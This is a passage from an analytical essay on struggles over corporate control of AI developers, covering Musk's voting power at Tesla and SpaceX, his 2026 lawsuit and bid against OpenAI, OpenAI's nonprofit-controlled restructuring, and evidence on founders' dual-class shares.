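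Charles Elson, a corporate governance scholar, called the package "a distraction from the real story, which is complete control". Kevin Murphy, a finance professor who had been an expert witness for Tesla in defence of Musk's 2018 award, admitted that the Mars goal was "pretty pie-in-the-sky" but thought Musk was "an all-or-nothing kind of guy" who would not want an easy payday. Murphy may be right about the money, but his defence does not explain why Musk should have the votes before he earns the payout. Musk and both companies did not respond to Reuters.

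Large investors objected to SpaceX's rules before the offering. In a letter, CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, and two New York officials criticised about half a dozen of them, including one giving ten votes a share. According to Fortune (2026), they relied on press reports that gave Musk 79% of the votes with 42% of the equity, and every rule they criticised later appeared in the filing. Reuters journalist Echo Wang had reported in April that other provisions would limit shareholders' influence over board elections and force some legal disputes into arbitration. She added that such structures are common at founder-led technology companies.

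That is a fair point in SpaceX's defence, and nobody had to buy the shares. But buyers can only accept the risk to their own money. After the offering, no shareholder could stop Musk, and if AGI is as powerful as he has said since 2015, that will also affect many people who never bought a share.

### A merger with Tesla

A merger of SpaceX and Tesla could extend this arrangement to the robots. Musk confirmed in October 2026 that special committees of both boards were discussing one. Barclays analysts estimated that if SpaceX bought Tesla at the companies' current values, Musk would own about 37% of the combined company and have 56% of its votes. Those votes would come from his SpaceX shares, so he would not have to build any robots to get them. The merger would also remove the operating goals from his Tesla award, although Tesla's value would still have to rise from about $1.6 trillion to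 $2 trillion before he received any shares from the award.

With 56% of the votes, Musk would prevail even if every other shareholder opposed him. That would break the condition he set in January 2024, that he have influence but that other shareholders still be able to overturn him. He has called the merger "a good idea" because the companies' work overlaps. That may well be true, but the companies could presumably merge under rules that gave him fewer votes.

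Tesla's other shareholders can still block a merger with SpaceX. It needs the approval of more than half of all outstanding shares, so shares that are not voted count against it. If 70% of the shares were voted and Musk backed the deal with a 20% stake, he would still need three-fifths of the other votes. On 3 December 2026 shareholders re-elected Musk and Denholm to the board, although ISS and Glass Lewis had opposed Denholm, who leads Tesla's side of the talks. She told the meeting that the companies had made progress but had not reached an agreement, according to CNA's *Tesla, SpaceX yet to agree on mega merger*. Musk says he has recused himself from the discussions, but SpaceX says any deal would need his approval.

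## Musk's bid for OpenAI and the 2026 trial

While Musk was asking Tesla's shareholders for more votes, he was trying to remove the people who ran OpenAI. He sued the company in a California state court in early 2024, dropped that case in June and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. In November he widened it with an amended complaint that added two plaintiffs, xAI and Shivon Zilis (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Zilis had carried messages between Musk and OpenAI's founders in 2017. OpenAI says she later joined its board and stepped down as Musk prepared to launch xAI.

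### What Musk asked the court to do

Musk accused Altman and Brockman of exploiting his altruism, by pretending to share his concern about AI in order to lure him into funding their venture. His complaint contained 26 claims, but the case depended mainly on the idea of a charitable trust. Someone who gives money for a particular charitable purpose can create such a trust, and whoever accepts the money must then use it for that purpose. Fortune (2025) explained that the case would turn on whether Musk had struck a binding agreement of this kind with Altman and Brockman when he gave about $45 million to establish OpenAI. (Later reports put his donations at $38 million.)

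By the eve of the trial, Musk was seeking as much as $134 billion in damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm, according to Fortune (2026). Other reports put the figure at $150 billion. He also wanted the judge to make OpenAI a nonprofit research organisation again and to remove Altman and Brockman from their jobs.

The orders Musk sought would not have given him a vote at OpenAI. The nonprofit's directors would presumably have chosen the new chief executive, which counts against the idea that he was using the court to get the company for himself. But xAI would have gained a great deal if OpenAI had lost its two leading executives and much of its ability to raise money. Musk could have asked for the same orders whether he sincerely wanted to rescue a charity or wanted to cripple a competitor.

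Musk first tried to block OpenAI's planned conversion before trial, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025. She wrote that whether a charitable trust existed "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, and she pointed to evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. She also thought an unlawful conversion could harm the public enough to justify an early trial on that question.

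### The $97.4 billion offer

On 10 February 2025, three weeks before the judge ruled in his lawsuit, Musk and a group of investors including xAI offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, including its control of OpenAI. Altman publicly rejected the offer the same day. On 12 February, Musk's lawyers told the court that he would withdraw it if the directors preserved the charity's mission and stopped the conversion. The board unanimously rejected the offer on 14 February. Its chair, Bret Taylor, said OpenAI was not for sale and described the bid as an attempt to disrupt a competitor.

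The offer could hurt OpenAI even if the board refused it. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI had originally proposed a restructuring in which the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business. A charity has to receive fair value for giving up such control. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had been reviewing the plan since October 2024 and retained the investment bank Moelis to advise her. Musk's bid put a public price on control, so the directors would have had to explain accepting less from OpenAI's own managers and investors.

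Musk therefore stood to gain whether he acquired OpenAI or only made its conversion more expensive. OpenAI later called the offer a sham in counterclaims against him. The best evidence in his favor is his promise to withdraw the offer if OpenAI stayed a charity, since someone who only wanted to own it would be unlikely to promise that. But staying a charity would also have made it harder for OpenAI to raise the billions it needed to compete with xAI.

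The directors had good reason to refuse. A sale would have given Musk, who by then owned a rival laboratory, the control that his co-founders denied him in 2017. Nothing the bidders announced would have limited his power afterwards. Because the directors' duty was to the charity's mission, they could turn down any price on those grounds. Their case would have been much weaker if they had then handed control to somebody else for less.

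The charity ended up better off by refusing Musk's bid. At the end of October it still controlled OpenAI and owned shares worth about $130 billion, a third more than Musk had offered. This was only a paper value, and OpenAI's share price had risen steeply since February.

### Votes for the nonprofit

A few days after the board's refusal, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit, which would let its board overrule large investors and fend off an unwanted bidder such as Musk. OpenAI's leaders had been planning to end the nonprofit's control, but Musk's bid had given them a reason to keep it. As an ordinary company, OpenAI might have been open to another hostile bid, because shareholders who elect a board can sell their shares to anyone.

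In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman had pointed to the danger of Musk having absolute control to argue that nobody should have it. The reported plan addressed only the narrower danger that the wrong person might buy OpenAI, and would have left the existing directors as hard to remove as before. Altman was one of them, and the others had kept their seats in the settlement that brought him back, or had joined the board then or later. The plan differed in an important way from what Musk had asked for, because no single person would have held the special votes. But it would have left shareholders equally powerless whether they thought the directors were being reckless with AGI or wanted to use AGI to rule.

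It is hard to say how much Musk's bid changed the outcome. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. Jennings credited "engagement and prompting" by herself and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. Both officials had an interest in claiming credit, but they could also have sued to block the original plan, and OpenAI needed their agreement far more than Musk's.

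### Who owns OpenAI and who appoints its directors

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. Its business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation.

| Holder | Share of the equity | Power to appoint directors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | About 26% | All of them |
| Microsoft | About 27% | None |
| Employees and other investors | About 47% | None |

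San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reported the foundation's stake in OpenAI. The foundation will receive more shares if the company's value grows tenfold over 15 years.

The foundation's power comes from a special class of stock, Class N, rather than from its 26% stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, only the foundation's board can appoint the company's directors for as long as the foundation keeps this stock, and it can also remove them. A hostile buyer who acquired every share owned by Microsoft, the employees and the other investors would have about 74% of the equity but still could not appoint one director. OpenAI had ended up with much the same defence that the Financial Times had described in February.

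The foundation has the "sole" power to appoint directors, but its power to remove them is not labeled "sole", so shareholders may also have some right to remove them. Even then, the foundation would choose the replacements. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or issue more Class N stock. It needs the same approval to create new shares that vote on directors, with certain exceptions for Class B stock.

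Only the foundation's board can give up the Class N stock, so a hostile buyer cannot take control without the directors' consent. The directors could still hand over control if they changed their minds about the mission or a particular buyer.

### What the attorneys general required

Under Delaware law, the state's elected attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, and California's, Rob Bonta, set conditions before agreeing not to object to OpenAI's restructuring. The conditions cover safety, control of the company, membership of the two boards and what OpenAI must report.

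On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation must usually weigh its mission together with shareholders' profits. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even if it passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and see the information its directors receive. This partly addresses a problem from 2023, when outside directors had to depend on Altman for information about safety reviews.

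The conditions do much less to separate the two boards. Within a year, the foundation had to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who did not also serve on the company's board. All the others could serve on both, and would then be supervising themselves. They must take annual training to remind them that their duty is to the mission, which the company's own compliance chief helps provide.

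Bonta also obtained regular meetings with both organisations and 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or any material reduction in the rights of its Class N stock. He can hire experts to examine such a plan at the foundation's expense. The notice gives him time to go to court, though not the power to veto the plan himself. OpenAI cannot withdraw from the memorandum without the state's consent, and a San Francisco court will settle disputes about it. The founders offered the public nothing comparable in 2015. But a future attorney general might take less interest, and the two sides could then end the agreement whenever it suited them.

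Critics disagreed about how much this mattered. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. He overlooked the board's dismissal of the chief executive in November 2023, but the chief executive was reinstated within five days, so the episode hardly refutes him. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the conversion, was more positive. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions and judged the result "a substantial improvement" on the first proposal, though still contrary to the charitable mission.

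Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). "Hastily" is unfair, since Jennings had spent more than a year on her review, but Toberoff was right that the deal did not settle Musk's case. The California memorandum includes a clause to that effect.

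The conditions will also apply if OpenAI sells shares to the public. Wehner (2026) reports in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that on 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the US securities regulator, but had not decided when to go ahead. Investors cannot learn from a confidential filing what votes they would get. If the Class N arrangement stays as it is, buyers of ordinary shares will be unable to appoint directors. OpenAI could change that only with the foundation's approval, and would have to warn Bonta first if the change took away the foundation's sole right to appoint them.

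### From the January ruling to the jury

OpenAI asked Gonzalez Rogers for summary judgment, which would have ended Musk's main claims without a trial. A judge grants this only if no reasonable jury could find for the other side. On 15 January 2026, in a ruling published by FindLaw, she sent to trial all four claims it covered against OpenAI and its leaders: breach of charitable trust, two kinds of fraud, and unjust enrichment, which means keeping gains that in fairness belong to someone else. She also narrowed the claims against Microsoft but kept it in the case, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026).

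Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that OpenAI called the lawsuit "baseless" and part of a pattern of harassment. The judge thought the evidence was unclear, so the ruling showed that Musk's case was more than a stunt but not that he was likely to win.

Three days before the trial, she agreed to Musk's request to streamline it. Only two of his 26 claims went before the jury, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and with them the related accusation that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust. The fraud claims were dropped, so the jurors no longer had to decide whether Altman and Brockman had defrauded Musk. Jury selection began in Oakland on 27 April, and both sides still spent three weeks attacking each other's honesty.

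### Two accounts of the same company

Musk told jurors the case was "actually very simple" because "it's not OK to steal a charity", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He said he had given money to a laboratory that was meant to benefit everyone, and that Altman and Brockman had then shifted it towards profit without his knowledge and enriched themselves. He cited the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 as evidence of the same deceptiveness, and said he had understood only that year how far OpenAI had changed.

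OpenAI argued that nobody had promised it would stay a nonprofit forever. It said Musk had donated without conditions, had known about the plans for a for-profit company, and had wanted to control that company himself. By its account, he left when the others refused, predicted that they would fail, and sued only after they had succeeded and he had started a competitor. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told the jury, "Mr. Musk may have the Midas touch in some areas, but not in AI." Altman said he had once thought very highly of Musk, but felt that Musk had "abandoned us" and "jeopardized the mission".

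Much of both accounts could be true. Musk may have wanted control in 2017 and sued to help xAI, and OpenAI's leaders may still have misused a charity. Charitable trust law concerns what a donor and a charity agreed and what happened to the money, so Musk's motives would not excuse a breach. But they damage his credibility as a witness to that agreement. It is difficult for him to argue that making a profit was in itself a betrayal, because he had proposed a for-profit OpenAI with himself in charge. His best reply is that he proposed a change all the founders would make together, and never agreed that the others could make it without him.

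OpenAI's lawyers also said that the restructuring was necessary to compete in an expensive race with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026). The founders had cited the same rival in 2015 as a reason to create a nonprofit laboratory, but by 2026 OpenAI was using it to argue that a nonprofit was not enough. OpenAI may well be right, given the cost of computing. But if an organisation can change its structure whenever it needs to keep up with a dangerous competitor, the structure does little to constrain it, because there will nearly always be such a competitor.

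Fear of AGI in the wrong hands came up repeatedly in testimony, but it had little bearing on the legal questions. Jurors did not have to decide whether Altman or Musk would be more dangerous in control of AGI, or whether AGI would give anyone that much power.

### A verdict about dates

The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours on 18 May and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory because Musk sought remedies that a judge traditionally decides, so Gonzalez Rogers had to make the final findings. She accepted the verdict that day and issued a written order on 20 May. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (quoted in Goldman (2026), *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

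Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. Because he filed his complaint in August 2024, the cut-off dates were August 2021 and August 2022. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives November 2021 for a third claim, probably the one against Microsoft, since that date is three years before he amended his complaint. OpenAI had created its for-profit arm and taken Microsoft's first billion dollars in 2019, so Musk had to explain why it took him several years to see the problem.

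Musk called the outcome a technicality and insisted, "The only question is WHEN they did it!" Under the verdict form, the jurors had to stop if they found the claims late, so they never ruled on the accusations themselves. But to find the claims late, they had to reject an important part of his story, that he could not reasonably have known enough to sue until much later. This fits OpenAI's claim that he had long known what it was doing, though he could have known and still been wronged.

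No court has therefore decided whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman breached one, whether they enriched themselves unjustly, or whether Microsoft helped them. The judge came closest in March 2025, when she called the first question a toss-up. The verdict also sets no rule about when a charity's leaders may turn its work into a business, and its main lesson for donors who suspect a laboratory of abandoning its purpose is to sue quickly.

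### Two appeals and an unfinished case

Musk immediately said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. But part of the case was still before Gonzalez Rogers, and a party normally cannot appeal until the court has decided the whole case. On 19 May he asked her to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. She had not done so, and he had not filed a notice of appeal, when *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal article on Mondaq, described the case some time after 10 August.

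If Musk appeals, he will face the difficulty the judge mentioned after the verdict. When someone should have known about a wrong is largely a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn a trial judge's factual findings. The jury's verdict may help OpenAI less than it seems because it was only advisory. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026) that an advisory verdict can make a result look more legitimate but technically has "no standing" with a higher court.

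The appeal that Musk's side has reportedly already taken to the Ninth Circuit is in a different lawsuit, in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets by hiring its employees. In June 2026 another judge, Rita Lin, dismissed that case because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, to take the trade secrets, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI appealed in July, as MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported. The appeal does not concern OpenAI's founding or its nonprofit, and a win for xAI would not revive the claims that Musk lost in May.

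The rest of the original case is mostly about competition. Musk and xAI allege that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out competitors by discouraging OpenAI's investors from funding them and by giving each other exclusive rights to technology and computing. In June Gonzalez Rogers expressed doubt about these claims because of the "fierce competition" in AI, but she asked for fuller arguments before deciding. Competition among several strong laboratories is also some evidence against the fear that one company will control AGI alone, though it does not rule out a decisive lead later.

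On 1 July she appointed a mediator, R. David Proctor, to try to settle the whole dispute. If he fails, he will help her manage the competition claims. OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk and xAI for unfair competition and interference with its business prospects are also still pending. Musk and xAI denied them on 10 August. Unless the parties settle, a court may have to decide whether the $97.4 billion offer was a genuine attempt to buy OpenAI.

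## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The jurors in Oakland heard three weeks of argument about motives but did not have to rule on them. Every dispute since 2013 also raises the question of whether people fought over these companies because they feared who might control AGI, or would have fought anyway.

| Dispute | Feared holder | Who acted, and how | Limit they offered on themselves | Could others enforce it? | Outcome |
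|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's lead, 2013–15 | Page, Hassabis | Musk tried to stop the DeepMind sale, then founded OpenAI with Altman and others | A small nonprofit board | Only through charity law | Google bought DeepMind; OpenAI became its rival |
| DeepMind and Google, 2013–21 | Google's managers | DeepMind's founders sought an ethics board, then independence | Review by a board on which they reportedly sat | Unclear, as the contract is secret | Google ended the talks |
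| For-profit OpenAI, 2017–18 | Google, Hassabis | Musk sought a majority stake, the top job and four board seats, then a Tesla merger | Control that would "change quickly" | No | His co-founders refused and he left |
| The same talks | Musk | Sutskever and Brockman refused him unilateral control | To be "easily firable" | No contract followed | OpenAI stayed under its nonprofit |
| Microsoft's licence, 2019–26 | Microsoft | OpenAI reserved AGI for itself | None at first; an expert panel from 2025 | Microsoft could, through the panel | Microsoft keeps the models until 2032 |
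| Anthropic, 2020–26 | Altman, careless developers, authoritarian states | Seven founders built their own laboratory | A trust that elects most directors | On paper, unless founders and staff override it | Founders hold 50.1% of general votes |
| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | Altman | Four directors voted him out | None | No, though staff forced most of them out | Altman returned within five days |
| Tesla and SpaceX, 2024–26 | Activist shareholders | Musk asked for 25% of Tesla's votes and kept over 80% of SpaceX's | Dismissal if he went "insane" | By Tesla's board; hardly at SpaceX | Tesla's shareholders approved his award |
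| Musk's lawsuit and bid, 2024–26 | Altman, Microsoft | Musk sued, and offered $97.4 billion for control | None announced | No | The board refused; he sued too late |
| OpenAI's defence, 2025 | Musk | The directors kept nonprofit control | Conditions agreed with two attorneys general | Yes, in court | The foundation appoints every director |

Nearly everyone in the table wanted a firm limit on somebody else. Firm limits on themselves are rarer and mostly appear where an outsider could challenge or block their plans. For example, two attorneys general could have sued over OpenAI's restructuring, and Microsoft had to consent to it. Anthropic's founders are the main exception, because no outsider is known to have forced them to set up their trust.

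Most of these fights began when a great deal of money was about to arrive or change hands, as with the DeepMind sale, the for-profit plan, Microsoft's investment and OpenAI's restructuring. Altman's dismissal fits this pattern least well. The fear had existed for years, so it cannot by itself explain the timing of the fights.

### Four tests of a stated fear

Nobody can observe a motive directly, but four kinds of behavior would suggest that someone's fear of a rival controlling AGI is sincere. The person voices the fear privately before there is a dispute to win, gives something up to act on it, accepts the same limit they want to put on others, and asks for something that would reduce the danger they name. Someone could do all four and still have other motives.

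Musk's fear of Google easily passes the test of privacy. His account on the witness stand, which traced OpenAI back to Page calling him a "specieist" (Fortune, 2026), suited his case, but he had told Hassabis in 2013 that Page should not control AI, and he complained about DeepMind in emails more than a year before he asked to control OpenAI. Sutskever had doubts about Altman six years before he voted to dismiss him, and Amodei recorded his own doubts as they arose. Sutskever and Brockman's fear of Musk first appears in August 2017, two weeks into the talks. The late date weakens the evidence less than it seems to, because there was no plan to give Musk control until then.

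Private evidence of the fear is lacking for two of the feared parties. No OpenAI founder is known to have written privately that Microsoft might end up with AGI, and there is no early private sign of Musk's fear of activist shareholders. The closest is his reported remark in 2017 that he had been burned before by lacking full control, but that was not about AGI.

Acting on his fear of Google cost Musk money. According to Brockman's notes from November 2017, which OpenAI published, Musk said he had not expected to supply 70% of the cash. OpenAI also says he declined several offers of equity in its for-profit arm. When he saw the 2019 announcement of that arm, he asked only that OpenAI state explicitly that he had no financial interest in it. These accounts come from his opponents, who gain nothing by them.

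Brockman also judged Musk's fear by what Musk would give up for it. Zilis had told him that Musk would of course not risk his own money to supply the billions OpenAI needed, or give up on Mars. If Musk really thought AGI would come first and "change everything", Brockman wrote, "then why not?" By OpenAI's account, Zilis also said that Musk might revive the for-profit plan, but not for six to nine months, partly so that he could concentrate on producing Tesla's Model 3. The delay suggests that Musk did not think Google was close to permanent power. He could still have feared a danger some years away, since few people reorganise their lives around one. He was apparently worried enough to spend tens of millions of dollars, but not to neglect Tesla.

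Others risked more relative to what they had. Sutskever and Brockman risked losing both their main donor and a deal they hoped would make them rich. Amodei gave up a senior job, and two of the three outside directors who dismissed Altman lost their seats. Sutskever, Brockman and Amodei later became billionaires anyway, but they could not have counted on that. Musk's demands at Tesla and SpaceX provide little evidence on this test, because he would have given up nothing by getting what he wanted.

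The cases differ most over whether people would accept the limits on control that they argued for. Musk wrote in 2016 that no one person should control AI, and he told Tesla's shareholders that it should be possible to fire him if he went mad. *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which owns xAI, told investors that only a vote of its Class B shareholders can remove him as chief executive or from the board. Musk holds nearly all of those shares. Lucian Bebchuk, a professor at Harvard Law School, told Wang and Binnie that this is uncommon even where a founder has control. Usually the board can dismiss the chief executive, and the founder's protection is the power to replace the board. Governance experts cautioned that the rule's full effect would depend on SpaceX's founding documents, but the rule is hard to reconcile with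 what Musk said about Tesla.

Sutskever and Brockman offered to be easy to fire, but nobody wrote the offer into a contract. Anthropic's founders made a real concession by letting trustees choose most of the directors, but they kept the 50.1% vote for seven people, any four of whom can direct it. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* reports that Benjamin Mann has no part in that vote, although he has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder.

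Musk's 2017 demand for most of OpenAI's shares and the top job was a poor match for the danger he named. OpenAI needed money to catch up with Google, but it did not obviously need Musk in control. A month after he left, Zilis told him that four or five large companies seemed willing to invest for a capped return, "just for access reasons" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). None of this money had arrived yet, but the companies' apparent interest suggests that investors might fund OpenAI without running it.

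Sutskever and Brockman feared that one person would control AGI and asked that no one person have that control, so their request matched their fear as closely as any in the table. PC Gamer called this the one area where OpenAI's leaders seemed to have a strong case. The directors of 2023 distrusted Altman and removed him, which also fits, though a merger with Anthropic would have put AGI in fewer hands. At Tesla, a quarter of the votes is a reasonable answer to a fear of activists, but at SpaceX Musk kept more than three times that share.

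People who refused to give someone else control generally do better on these tests than people who asked for it. The results may make them look a little better than they are, because it is easier to deny power to another person than to decline it oneself. Refusing could also benefit the people who refused, since the founders who turned Musk away kept the company.

### Money, titles, rivalry and distrust

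The need for capital explains much of the form these companies took, including why OpenAI wanted a for-profit arm and why xAI needed a rich parent company. CNA's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO* reports that SpaceX's capital spending on AI more than doubled in 2025, to $12.7 billion, while its profitable satellite business helped cover the losses. But investors who supply that much money normally ask for voting rights in return. The need for capital should therefore weaken a founder's control, and it cannot explain why Musk kept so much of it.

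The prospect of personal wealth motivated some people, including Brockman, who asked in his journal how he would get to a billion dollars. Musk's lawyers also pointed to OpenAI's dealings with Stripe, Cerebras and Helion, companies in which Altman has a financial stake, according to Axios. These stakes gave Altman a possible reason to want to stay in charge, but they don't show that he acted on it. Greed explains Musk's behavior less well, at least after 2018, since he turned down equity in what became one of the most valuable companies in the world.

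In September 2017, Musk insisted on being chief executive. By November, according to Brockman's notes, he was offering to "diminish my own title" if that would bring in donors. The title may have mattered less to him than being in charge of anything publicly associated with him. In January 2018 he told the others that he would not stay in a position where "the perception of my influence and time doesn't match the reality". He seems to have minded taking the blame for a laboratory he did not run.

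Each side saw the other as a rival. Brockman wrote that raising the money would prove to Musk that Brockman and Sutskever could beat him "even at something he's great at". OpenAI argued at trial that Musk had tried to hire away its staff for a competing company and so had "unclean hands", a defence against people who have themselves behaved badly in the matter they are suing over. The jurors never reached this defence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Commercial advantage explains the lawsuit's timing well, but it is a poor explanation for Musk's conduct in 2017, when he had no AI company to protect.

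Personal distrust best explains who opposed whom. Sutskever, Brockman, Amodei and the 2023 directors all objected to someone they had worked with closely. During the 2017 talks, Musk invited his co-founders to ask former colleagues about him, and one said he tended to vilify people who quit his companies. But distrust is hard to separate from the fear of AGI. At most companies, a domineering or evasive boss is a nuisance, and colleagues can leave. If the company might one day decide the fate of the world, the same faults look like reasons to keep that person from gaining control.

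### Founders who keep control without mentioning AGI

If fear of a rival were the main reason founders kept control, the practice should be rare among companies with no such fear. It is common. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counts how many American companies had two or more classes of shares when they first sold stock to the public. Adding up his yearly figures gives:

| Years | Technology companies | Other companies |
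|---|---|---|
| 1980–2004 | 124 of 2,577 (5%) | 365 of 4,324 (8%) |
| 2005–2014 | 38 of 396 (10%) | 109 of 770 (14%) |
| 2015–2025 | 162 of 392 (41%) | 163 of 884 (18%) |

Ritter counts 15 of 31 technology companies in 2025 as having two classes of shares. He includes companies that no founder controls, so his figures overstate founder control. In *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, Adams and Ferreira (2026) count companies with unequal voting rights and find a similar rise, from about 10% of all listings in 2000 to about 35% in 2025. They find that the recent wave is concentrated in founder-led technology companies backed by venture capital, which describes much of the AI industry.

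Some of these founders took more voting power than Musk did. The usual ratio is ten votes to one, but StubHub, which resells tickets, gave insiders 100 votes a share, and Snap sold the public shares with no votes at all, according to Renaissance Capital. Mark Zuckerberg received his extra votes before Facebook, a social network, went public in 2012, and his power grew as other early investors sold. He now controls a major AI developer through votes he got for reasons unrelated to AGI. Founders found protection from activist shareholders useful long before anyone cited robot armies as a reason for it. Facebook's parent company, Meta, resisted activists for years over children's safety, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the issue (The Straits Times).

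The best evidence about cause comes from a study of stock market listings between 1994 and 2019. *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) summarises the study, which tested whether founders keep control when they are in a strong bargaining position. After 2006, cloud computing made it much cheaper to start a company in some industries, so founders there depended less on venture capital. Companies in those industries then became more likely, relative to companies in other industries, to give founders control through extra votes. Founders also kept more control when private investors had a lot of unspent money. This implies that many founders want control, and that how much they get depends largely on how eager investors are to buy.

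That fits the AI companies well. They need far more capital than a cloud start-up, but investors have been eager to provide it. The study also found that founders in a strong position are less likely to accept a fixed expiry date for their extra votes. Anthropic's founders agreed to an expiry that depends on how many of them remain rather than on a date.

Investors may not mind founder control. By Ritter's figures, technology companies with two share classes beat the market by about 14 percentage points on average in the three years after listing, while those with one class trailed it by about 15. This does not show that founder control causes good returns, since founders of the most promising companies can demand the most votes. Adams and Ferreira consider the evidence on how such control affects company value inconclusive, but suggest that researchers have paid too little attention to whether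 the founder's vision is worth preserving. Anthropic makes a version of this ordinary argument when it calls its founders "stewards of our mission".

AI founders' extra votes are weak evidence that they fear a rival controlling AGI, because many of them would probably have obtained such votes anyway. This doesn't show that the founders are insincere. If 41% of technology companies list with more than one share class, two picked at random would both do so about one time in six, so the fact that SpaceX and Anthropic both did is not very informative.

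The fear is easier to see where founders gave power away. At Anthropic, trustees with no financial stake choose most of the directors, and at OpenAI, a charity has the sole right to appoint the board. Both arrangements are unusual for a technology company. Worry about AGI is a plausible explanation, though in OpenAI's case so is pressure from two attorneys general. SpaceX's unusual rule makes Musk harder to remove, so it does not suggest that he was worried about his own power.

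### Few cases, and mostly the same people

Musk is involved in six of the ten disputes in the table and OpenAI in eight, so they are not independent tests of the same idea. Sutskever refused Musk control in 2017 and voted against Altman in 2023, and both decisions may reflect his own caution. Musk's habits likewise account for several of the disputes, and another founder with the same fear might have behaved quite differently.

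The table includes only cases in which someone voiced the fear and a dispute followed. It would omit founders who worried about a rival but quietly agreed to share power, and those who took control without giving a reason. It therefore cannot show how often the fear leads people to seek control or to accept limits.

Most of the private evidence comes from one lawsuit, so readers can study Brockman's journal but nothing comparable by Page, Hassabis or Zuckerberg. People whose private notes become public will tend to look more calculating than the others.

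Zilis's messages are a main source for what the co-founders demanded in August 2017. She is also the mother of four of Musk's children, which gave her personal reasons to favour him, but her testimony did not support his account of the founding commitments, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Her evidence therefore deserves extra weight where it hurts his case.

### Whether the fear or the wish came first

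Fear of a rival can make someone want control for the first time, or give a respectable reason to someone who already wanted it. The two are hard to tell apart in a single email, but they should look different over the years. If the fear created the desire for control, that desire should appear after the fear, concern only companies that might build AGI, and fade if someone trustworthy took charge. Someone who already wanted control would want it at other companies too, and would keep wanting it even as the feared rival changed.

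Musk mostly fits the second description. Altman testified that Musk had a rule of joining only ventures he controlled. The threat Musk named changed from Page to Hassabis to activist shareholders, but he wanted at least a quarter of the power both at OpenAI in 2017 and at Tesla in 2024. His fear also led him to act in ways that gave him no control, such as warning President Obama about AI. It was probably why he wanted another AI laboratory to exist, but he wanted to run it because he was in the habit of seeking control.

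For Sutskever and Brockman, the fear seems to have come first, and it made them want to limit control more than to hold it themselves. Amodei's motive is less clear. According to Sutskever, Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research before he left, so he already wanted authority. But if he had wanted only authority, he probably would not have split the founders' votes seven ways and let a trust choose most of the board. Altman's colleagues could not work out in 2017 why he wanted to be chief executive, and nothing published since has settled the question.

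Wanting control may also encourage the fear. People who want to lead a laboratory have a reason to believe that its rivals are dangerous and close to success, and Musk thought it better to overestimate competitors in any case. Someone who does not sincerely hold the fear can still use it to gain power, because other people may sincerely act on it. On the day OpenAI launched, when its first researchers expected large counteroffers from DeepMind, Altman told Musk that the researchers were saying DeepMind did not have "'do the right thing' on their side".

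## Whether the danger of a rival's control justifies taking control

Someone who wants control for bad reasons can still give a good argument for it, so doubts about Musk's motives do not settle whether he or anybody else should have had control. The argument for taking control to stop a rival assumes that somebody will control AGI, perhaps permanently, and that if the founder doesn't, someone worse will.

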